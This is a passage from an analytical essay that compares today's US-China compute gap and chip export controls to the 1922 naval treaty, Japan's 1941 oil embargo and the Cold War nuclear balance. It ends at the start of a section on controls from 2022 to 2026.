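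Battleships had no civilian use, so scrapping them hurt navies and shipyards but saved taxpayers money. Nobody could turn a merchant ship into a battleship, so the treaty needed only a light rule for merchant ships. It banned preparing them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches. Data centres can switch between civilian and military work. A limit that exempted civilian chips would do little to limit military computing, and one that included them would restrict much of the economy.

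Security at home may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Distance and the ban on new bases gave Japan's smaller fleet an advantage near its own coast. An AI system can attack a computer network from anywhere, so a country with less compute gains no similar advantage from fighting close to home. China's main protection against a stronger rival is its nuclear arsenal. A fixed share of compute would give China security comparable to Japan's in 1922 only if China believed that the larger American share could not threaten that arsenal.

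## The 1941 oil embargo and Japan's decision for war

In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, and within weeks American oil stopped reaching Japan. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. People who fear that chip controls could start a war often cite this case, because losing access to oil seems to have pushed a weaker state into attacking a much stronger one. The strength of the comparison depends on how the oil shortage affected Japanese planning and how much of the pressure for war had other causes.

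### From export licences to the freeze

Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States, according to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009). The United States produced 63 per cent of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) produced only 3 per cent, but they were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

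The United States gradually used this dependence to punish Japan for its war in China. In January 1940 it ended its trade treaty with Japan. In July Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt power to restrict exports needed for national defence, and he stopped sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some lubricants, steel and scrap iron. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper and several other metals in January 1941. He let other oil sales continue because he thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oil fields.

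Japan tried to negotiate for Dutch oil, but the talks collapsed on 18 June 1941. On 2 July its leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could threaten the Dutch East Indies, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan had therefore already chosen to expand southwards when it lost American oil. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July. Britain and the Netherlands did the same, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

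Japan's leaders had misjudged the American response. They had put the chance of a complete economic break at 50 percent at most, according to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history that former Japanese officers wrote for the American occupation. A companion volume, *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, describes the embargo as a complete surprise. These officers had reason to portray Japan as cornered, so statements made in 1941 are better evidence of what its leaders thought.

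### How long the oil would last

Japanese estimates of how long the oil would last ranged from weeks to two years, largely because planners counted different stocks. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) left out fuel already issued to the armed forces. On that basis, Japan had six weeks of heavy oil, two and a half months of ordinary petrol and one to five months of aviation fuel. In September the board's president, Suzuki Teiichi, told a conference attended by the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). Record puts the whole stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption.

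In late October the board forecast what would happen if Japan went to war in December and captured the southern oil fields within four or five months. Japan would start with 8.4 million tons of oil, not counting fuel at the navy's forward bases.

| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (million tons) | Left at the end of the year (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.6 | 0.15 |
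| Third | 5.3 | 0.7 |

These figures imply that Japan would use 5 million tons in the second year, so the reserve at the end of that year would last about 11 days. The board expected that if Japan waited until March to attack, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year and Japan would be unable to go on fighting.

### Better now than later

Japan's navy had 70 per cent of the American tonnage in late 1941, and it correctly projected that this ratio would fall steeply as the ships Congress had authorised in 1940 entered service. As a rough approximation, Lanchester's rule values a fleet by the square of its numbers, so if the ratio halved, Japan's relative strength would fall to a quarter of its earlier level.

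| | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | American losses in a fight to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70% | 29% |
| 1942 | 65% | 24% |
| 1943 | 50% | 13% |
| 1944 | 30% | 5% |

In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, warned the September conference that Japan's oil stocks were shrinking every day and that by late 1942 American forces would be too strong to oppose. The conference agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, would not make that decision and resigned on 16 October. His successor, General Tōjō Hideki, held another conference on 5 November, which gave the diplomats until the end of the month and set the attack for early December.

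Few of these men expected to win a long war. Nagano admitted in the same speech that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. Suzuki warned that industrial output would fall by about half for a time, and that Japan would need two years to make full use of the captured resources. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, promised to "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence in what would follow. Official planners thought an American surrender almost impossible, but hoped that Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain would turn American opinion against the war.

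Attacking the United States would not by itself give Japan any oil. The Japanese navy insisted on an attack because it assumed that the Americans would fight for the British and Dutch colonies anyway, and that American forces in the Philippines could cut the route south. Roosevelt did privately promise Britain such support a few days before Pearl Harbor. But Record doubts that Congress would have declared war over European colonies, since the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote in August. Japan's decision to respond to the embargo by attacking the United States thus rested on a belief about American politics that may have been wrong.

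### Did Roosevelt mean to stop the oil?

Roosevelt described the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck that he could jerk now and then. Each Japanese purchase required a State Department export licence and a Treasury permit to release frozen dollars. Roosevelt expected officials to keep approving smaller oil shipments, but they approved none. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the three-person committee in charge, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. Roosevelt was then meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland, and the secretary of state was on holiday. Acheson believed that no rational Japanese leader would attack the United States.

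The standard accounts treat the total embargo as unintended, according to An Jae-ik's (2024) Korean study of how the freeze became an embargo. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own authority. Lehmann (2009) instead describes the embargo as a purposeful step in an American policy dating from soon after the First World War. In *Pearl Harbor*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude that Roosevelt knew about the total embargo and wanted war with Japan as a way into the war in Europe. Most historians reject the idea that he was trying to provoke an attack, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban*.

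Roosevelt probably did not intend a total embargo in July. Two days after the freeze he was still warning that cutting off oil would send Japan into the Dutch East Indies, and his military chiefs wanted to concentrate on Germany. But he found out about the cut-off after returning from Newfoundland in August and left it in place until December. Even if the embargo began as a bureaucratic accident, the record suggests that he kept it because he did not want to appear to retreat, or had come to think a Japanese advance was inevitable.

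### Why Japan chose war

The political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the view that Japan's leaders were irrational. In a passage Record quotes, he describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Both were bad partly because American policy had moved from deterrence, which threatens a state with harm if it takes a new step, to coercion, which inflicts harm until the state gives something up. By the autumn the United States wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before trade could resume, and Japan's leaders feared that it would ask for Manchuria next. Japan's ambassador proposed returning to the position before July, and the top American commanders supported this as a way to gain time. Washington refused, so Japan would have kept losing fuel even if it had advanced no further.

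Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory, as summarised in Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), holds that whether trade promotes peace depends on how states expect it to develop, and on whether they think dependence will benefit them or leave them vulnerable. This fits the timing of Japan's attack, since Japan had relied on American oil for years without attacking the United States. But *An Economic Theory of War* objects that such theories do not explain where the expectations come from. Japan's expectations came partly from its own expansion, which kept provoking new restrictions.

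Other accounts begin with the war in China, where the Japanese army had already lost 180,000 men. On 12 October the foreign minister told four colleagues that a deal with Washington was still possible, according to documents held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. Tōjō, then war minister, refused to withdraw from China. The army had never assessed the United States as an enemy and left that question to the navy, which never plainly said that it could not win. American officials miscalculated too. In a 1941 memo, the State Department's Far Eastern experts argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies.

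These accounts explain different parts of the decision. The war in China led Japan to reject the American terms, and the loss of oil made it unwilling to wait. Even if the oil had kept flowing, the naval ratio would still have given Japan a motive to fight early. But Japan had no plan for a simultaneous war against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands until after the freeze, so the embargo probably did much to move Japan from a general fear of decline to setting a date for war.

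### Does the comparison with chips hold?

The world now exports more chips than oil and gas by value, about $1.61 trillion a year against $1.53 trillion, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis cited in *Is Chips the New Oil?* (Ke, 2026). The comparison with 1941 depends more on what happens when supplies stop than on the size of the trade.

Unlike a warship without fuel, a data centre that gets no new chips can keep running on its old ones. Chip denial is therefore closer to Japan's falling naval ratio than to its shrinking oil stocks, because China would fall further behind without losing what it already had. Rented chips are an exception, since Washington could cut off access to them within hours. If rental adds 60 per cent to the chips China has acquired openly, as King thought possible, rented chips make up a little over a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies, counting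 smuggled chips in the total. That is a much smaller share than the roughly 80 per cent of Japan's oil supply that the embargo removed.

Japan could also hope to end its oil shortage by conquest. It expected to overrun the Dutch East Indies in 150 days and, by the third year, to produce more oil from the captured fields than it used. Chip factories are much easier to ruin than oil fields, and they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so an invader of Taiwan could not count on running them. China might still gain by depriving its rival of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's.

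Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive than anything Japan's leaders had to consider. They planned to hold a ring of Pacific islands until the Americans tired of fighting and made peace. China would be attacking a country that could destroy its cities within an hour. This is a strong but not conclusive reason to doubt the comparison, because Japan's leaders were also counting on a limited war. A Chinese government might make the same mistake by expecting the conflict to stay limited after a cyberattack or a strike on a few data centres.

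China also has a better alternative to war than Japan had, and so more reason to wait. Suzuki told his colleagues that synthetic fuel could not replace oil in any useful quantity. By contrast, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output this year to equal nearly three-quarters of all the compute that Chinese companies had openly acquired by the end of 2025, although some of it depends on foreign memory. The threat of losing access can itself encourage substitutes. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Europe, Russia and China each developed a satellite navigation system because they might lose access to the American one. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Some restricted technology also gets through the current controls, and China is better at evading controls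 than the Soviet Union was, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

China can retaliate without fighting, most obviously by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan had no comparable leverage over the American economy. The American demands also differ, since chip controls do not require China to give up territory.

Commentators have compared US chip controls to the 1941 oil embargo for years. In 2020 The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* asked whether a ban on chips for Huawei might have the same effect as the embargo. In 2022 the Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supported the new controls, though its title warned that they made war more likely. China has not attacked, but this is only mild evidence against the comparison,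 because the controls have never cut China off from chips as completely as the embargo cut Japan off from oil.

### What would make the comparison stronger

Chips would become more like oil if China's armed forces and economy came to depend on AI daily and much of that AI ran on rented foreign chips. Losing access would then shut down systems already in use. Cutting off legal sales, smuggling and the supply of parts for Chinese chip factories at the same time would add to the shock. The danger would be greater if Chinese memory production had failed to grow, since the hope of self-sufficiency is one of China's main reasons to wait. Officials could also cause a near-total cut-off without a presidential decision, because chip exports depend on licences, as oil exports did in 1941.

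A fixed deadline would matter even more. Nagano could name the year when American forces would become too strong. Chinese leaders would be in a similar position if they believed American AI would be able to disable their nuclear forces by a certain date. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about the history of sanctions, uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the sense that time is running out.

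*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis of this kind, in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless development slows, and the threat leads to a deal under which China monitors American AI projects and may receive a share of the benefits.

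Whether a real crisis ended the same way would depend on what each side demanded. A demand to slow AI development would leave the leading power intact, whereas the United States asked Japan to give up an empire. The comparison would be closest if the United States offered to restore China's access to chips only in return for a concession that no Chinese government could make, such as dropping its claim to Taiwan.

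## The Soviet Union as the lagging power, 1945 to 1987

Between 1945 and 1987 the United States went from a nuclear monopoly to rough equality with the Soviet Union, and the two never fought each other directly. For four years only the Americans had atomic bombs. They kept a wide lead into the 1960s and agreed to arms limits once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. By the 1980s they had fewer warheads than the Soviet Union but were far ahead in computers. Because the rivals stayed the same, their history shows the effect of a changing gap better than a comparison of different pairs of states would, although leaders and weapons also changed.

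The table uses rounded estimates that Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen made for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

| Total nuclear warheads | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1 |
| 1953 | 1,170 | 120 | 10 to 1 |
| 1957 | 5,500 | 660 | 8 to 1 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | 8 to 1 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1987 | 23,600 | 39,000 | 0.6 to 1 |

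The American lead in 1957 and 1962 was close to today's lead in compute. But the totals include short-range weapons that could not reach the other country, so they only roughly measure what each side could threaten.

### The monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission for atomic energy, proposed putting the technology under an international authority. An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. It also proposed that the authority do advanced research itself, because a mere enforcer would know too little to recognise new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators. Under his plan, the United States would eliminate its own bombs only after the authority could ensure that no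 other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, so that the Soviet Union could not use its veto.

The order of the steps created a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme and open its industry to inspection first, then trust the United States to disarm. If a later president had refused, Moscow would already have given up its main leverage. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, banning atomic weapons first and introducing controls afterwards. It would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs and trust a closed dictatorship not to build any.

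The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. Better terms would probably not have changed the outcome. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Soviet cables from late 1946 show that he accepted international inspection in principle, but only after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the talks, said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

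The Soviet Union also rejected a fixed share. In November 1948 Moscow instructed its delegation to treat production quotas for atomic material as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. Japan already had a strong navy when it accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American battle fleet, but the Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb, and a quota could have locked in its inferiority before it had anything to bargain with.

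Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, much as a country that steals model weights still needs chips to run them. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States had badly misjudged how long its advantage would last.

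### Why Washington rejected preventive war

In Powell's model, a leading power has a reason to attack when it expects to lose ground, and some Americans reasoned the same way. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress that the country needed either an enforceable world ban on atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" in them, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006). In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly urged the United States to become an aggressor for the sake of peace.

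Truman rebuked Matthews and dismissed a similar proposal from a former air force secretary as "bunk". The Air Force removed the head of its Air University after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. NSC-68, a major policy paper of 1950, explicitly rejected preventive war.

President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. After a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953, he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might drive the United States into war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best possible moment. In May 1954 a military study group briefed him on "deliberately precipitating war" before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. The following month he told the National Security Council that he had previously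 raised the question of fighting the Soviet Union and had always meant it seriously. But in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* claims that preventive war "never got a serious hearing", mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disagrees. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) traces how the expected loss of nuclear superiority shaped American policy between 1949 and 1954. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), which reviews his later work, Jervis says Trachtenberg found a much stronger impulse towards preventive war than many scholars had realised. Betts considers the analysis useful but thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to preventive war.

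A moral taboo can explain why there is less evidence of this thinking than one might expect. According to *Planning for Preventive War* (Gentile, 2000), striking first offended American ideals, so leaders who favoured it often expressed themselves cryptically. Eisenhower rejected the idea, but his private remarks show that it was taken seriously.

An American attack on the Soviet Union faced practical obstacles as well as moral aversion. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning. A committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. Allies were also unwilling, and American officials got no support from the British when they asked in July 1950 about attacking the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War.

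By the time the United States had enough bombs to exploit its nuclear lead, its chance to do so was closing. Trachtenberg argues in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) that NSC-68 called for military superiority so great that the Soviet Union would retreat without a fight. The United States began rearming in late 1950, but the balance took two years to change, and by then Truman was about to leave office. According to RAND, the American stockpile grew from about 250 bombs in 1950 to 1,000 by the summer of 1953, while the Soviet Union had about 50 in 1952. In January 1956, when the United States still had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, a secret study presented to Eisenhower concluded that even a month's warning of a Soviet attack would not prevent catastrophic American losses.

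The American nuclear lead was widest as a ratio when it was least useful for disarming the Soviet Union. By the time the United States could have destroyed most Soviet cities, the Soviet Union was becoming able to retaliate. A compute gap could likewise look overwhelming years before it let the leader do anything decisive, or become less important while remaining large.

Both presidents who rejected preventive war kept pre-emption as an option. Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs in 1956 that he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Soviet troops were moving against American forces. The United States had ruled out a planned war to preserve its lead, but crisis stability was still poor.

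The Soviet Union and its allies also took local risks despite the gap. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he had no atomic bombs. China entered the Korean War in 1950, when the Soviet Union had perhaps five.

### The imagined missile gap and Cuba

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite two months later. American intelligence had no reliable count of Soviet missiles, so it tried to estimate how many missiles Soviet factories could build. An estimate from early 1960 forecast that 140 to 200 would be ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his presidential campaign.

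New satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, still well above the true number. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

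Better information reassured the United States, which was ahead, but alarmed the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had used the illusion of a Soviet lead to pressure the West over Berlin, and everyone could now see that he had been bluffing. In 1962 he tried to narrow the gap quickly by sending missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America from its own territory but plenty of shorter-range ones. It planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba, probably enough to double the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians still argue over which motive mattered more.

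Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later put the American lead in long-range warheads at about 5,000 to 300, or 17 to 1. Even that lead could not make an attack safe. If each Soviet warhead had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving an American strike and reaching its target, independent of the others, the probability that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent with 300 warheads, compared with 5 per cent with five.

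A more limited attack had the same problem. An air strike on Cuba had to destroy every missile, because even one remaining missile could have hit an American city. The Air Force general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that it could destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles at best. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

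The crisis made both governments more cautious. Khrushchev's government told the Chinese Communists in 1963 that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle", as *Arms Control* recounts. But the Soviet Union also built missiles much faster, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. The Soviet Union backed down, but Khrushchev got something in return. The crisis is therefore limited evidence that the side with more nuclear weapons prevails. Two statistical studies published in the same journal issue in January 2013 tested that claim with more cases.

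In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) treats a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest in taking risks. The state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it should be willing to run a higher risk. He compared 26 pairs of opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001 and found that states with larger arsenals won more often, after controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and the ability to retaliate.

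In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 threats that states made from 1918 to 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear states were no more likely to get their way than others. Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them as punishment would have severe consequences for the state that did so.

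The two results can both be true because Kroenig studied who wins when both sides have nuclear weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether having them makes demands more effective against any opponent. But Kroenig's result is statistically weaker than it first looked. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that he had grouped the data incorrectly. The original analysis implied a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a relationship that strong if superiority made no difference. Correcting the error raised this to 3.9 per cent, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit.

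The result also depends on debatable choices about cases. Kroenig counted France as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no usable arsenal. Dropping Britain and France from the data, because they were American allies, weakened the relationship further. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. They warned against firm conclusions even on that point because there are so few cases.

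Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that governments know roughly how strong their rivals are before most crises begin, so a state that expects to lose can avoid the confrontation. The crises that happen are therefore unusually evenly matched, and superiority may have had its effect earlier, by discouraging some challenges. Relative nuclear strength should matter more in crises that take the target by surprise. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises work in different ways, so a single average across them may hide real effects.

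Judging from these studies, a large compute lead may discourage some challenges but is not a reliable way to win concessions. The studies are also better evidence about arsenals that can destroy cities than about technological advantages, which might let a state defend itself or disable an opponent without such destruction.

### Limits near parity

Talks on limiting nuclear forces began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had almost caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. In May 1972 the two countries signed an interim agreement that set ceilings on missile launchers for five years.

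| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 710 | 950 |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine ceiling, so the effective totals were about 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower total because it was ahead in areas the agreement did not count. It had more heavy bombers, allies with their own nuclear weapons, and missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. Each side could therefore claim that the agreement was fair.

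The other agreement signed that month, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. An amendment later cut the limit to one site.

Limiting defences against nuclear missiles improved both crisis stability and race stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. A defence that could stop 100 missiles would be nearly useless against the initial attack of 1,000, but it could stop all 100 missiles left to retaliate. Such a defence would mainly help whoever struck first. Each side would also have to build more missiles in case the other's defence worked.

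Parity in missiles was probably only one reason for the deal. The Soviet Union was behind in the computers and radars needed for missile defence, so it had reason to limit that competition before the gap widened. In the United States, a missile defence plan had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. As in 1922, the richer power was willing to limit a weapon it might not have paid for anyway.

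Each side could verify compliance with the ceilings using its own satellites, because missile silos are large and submarines take years to build. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit that number. The Soviet Union soon followed the United States in putting several warheads on each missile, and both arsenals became more destructive under the ceilings.

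### The gap moves to microelectronics

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States, but it was far behind in the chips that guided missiles, processed radar signals and ran factories. In the late 1960s it had decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's designs. Copying saved effort, but it meant Soviet engineers started after the original was on sale, and Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips in large numbers.

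Western governments tried to widen this gap through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 that kept lists of technology its members would not sell to communist countries. Its members were Japan and most of the NATO countries. Much of the restricted technology reached the Soviet Union anyway. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. An American government report of 1985 estimated that Western equipment, much of it acquired illegally, had helped to cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

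Even a lag of that size worried Soviet commanders. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned in 1984 that accurate long-range conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as nuclear ones. The journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him that American children played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov doubted that the country could catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that would require a political one. The government removed him from his post in September 1984.

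The Strategic Defense Initiative made the technology gap more threatening. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a research programme to make nuclear missiles obsolete, partly with weapons in space. It revived the danger, which the 1972 treaty was meant to avoid, that one side might attack from behind a shield. The Soviet Union had far more warheads than it needed for retaliation, but it could not be sure how many would get through a defence built with American computers.

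### The disputed war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within minutes' flight of Soviet territory. During the exercise the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

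American officials disagreed about how serious the 1983 war scare was. A CIA estimate in 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put the relationship on a hair trigger without realising it. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the scare was largely a myth and that Soviet intelligence understood Able Archer to be an exercise. The Soviet alert is well documented, but evidence that Soviet leaders came close to attacking is weak.

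The board also described a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power relative to an American score of 100. By its account, Soviet officials would have felt safe at 60 and preferred 70, while a score below 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority. In 1984 the score was 45. The Soviet Union then had about 36,000 warheads, against 23,000 for the United States, so its fear came more from trends in technology and the economy than from the size of its arsenal. A Chinese government could similarly feel threatened by American AI before it had suffered any loss that outsiders could measure.

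### The 1987 treaty

At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed to drastic cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the Strategic Defense Initiative to laboratories. By then many Soviet scientists thought that cheap decoys and extra warheads could defeat the planned missile defences. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles that did not require limits on the American programme.

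The treaty signed in December banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, which Soviet governments had long resisted.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that decline forced concessions like these. Soviet growth had stalled, and by their figures defence took 15 to 20 per cent of output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. Western companies were also spreading high-technology production across several countries, which made isolation from their networks more expensive. On this view, even conservative Soviet officials could see that the old policy was unaffordable, and Gorbachev's ideas were largely a response to economic pressure.

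Robert English replied in 2002 that decline left several options open. Gorbachev drew on reformist advisers who had long wanted to join the West instead of competing with it, whereas another leader might have cut costs while keeping up the confrontation. The timing partly supports English. The economy was already in trouble in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks, and policy changed only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. But his largest concessions came after falling oil prices added to the pressure in 1986. Decline probably made some retreat likely, while Gorbachev's leadership explains why it was so fast and one-sided.

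Schweller thought declining authoritarian states were the most likely to prefer preventive war, yet the Soviet Union, such a state, chose concessions. A large part of the reason was its nuclear arsenal, which let Gorbachev give up missiles, and later Eastern Europe, without fearing a Western invasion.

### What a secure arsenal supplied

American interest in preventive war was greatest between 1945 and 1954, when the United States expected to lose its advantage and the Soviet Union could not yet do much harm to the United States. That interest faded as Soviet retaliation became more certain, although the American lead was still about eight to one in 1962. When the Soviet Union had no bombs, it stole nuclear secrets and built its own. It bluffed and looked for shortcuts while it had few missiles, then accepted arms limits once it had nearly as many as the United States.

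Some agreements did not require parity. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests above ground and under water in 1963, when the Americans had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The treaty did not fix the size of either arsenal, so the Soviet Union did not have to accept inferiority in writing. When one power has much more compute than the other, a narrow agreement on dangerous uses of AI may therefore be easier to reach than a limit on compute itself.

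Espionage and the search for an advantage continued regardless of the size of the gap. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes research finding that states kept trying to undermine their rivals' ability to retaliate, although some theorists had expected secure arsenals to make the nuclear balance irrelevant. For example, the United States tracked Soviet submarines, and the Soviet Union had to work to keep them hidden.

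A lagging power with a secure nuclear arsenal could be safe without matching the leader. Once a few hundred of its warheads could survive an attack, a rival with ten times as many could still not disarm it. Nobody knows of a similar threshold for compute, beyond which a rival's extra chips would stop mattering. If recursive self-improvement works, a larger stock of chips might keep producing new advantages. Large data centres are also much easier to find than submarines, and a state could not use them to retaliate once they were destroyed. Some strategists propose the threat of sabotage as an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence.

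China has several hundred nuclear warheads, so a compute gap alone does not leave it defenceless. The Cold War suggests that China could tolerate a large gap for decades if its leaders trusted those weapons to survive a first strike. That would no longer hold if American AI could find China's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work against the few weapons left after a strike.

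## American chip export controls and China's responses, 2022 to 2026

CoCom tried to keep the Soviet Union behind in microelectronics, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China behind in AI chips. The controls are a direct test of what a compute gap does to a rivalry, because the leading power is widening the gap on purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes a strategy in which the controls slow the growth of China's compute while subsidies and foreign partnerships speed up the growth of America's. China has responded by making more of its own chips, getting American ones by other routes, and restricting exports that American industry needs, but so far it has not responded militarily.

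### From the first controls to licensed sales

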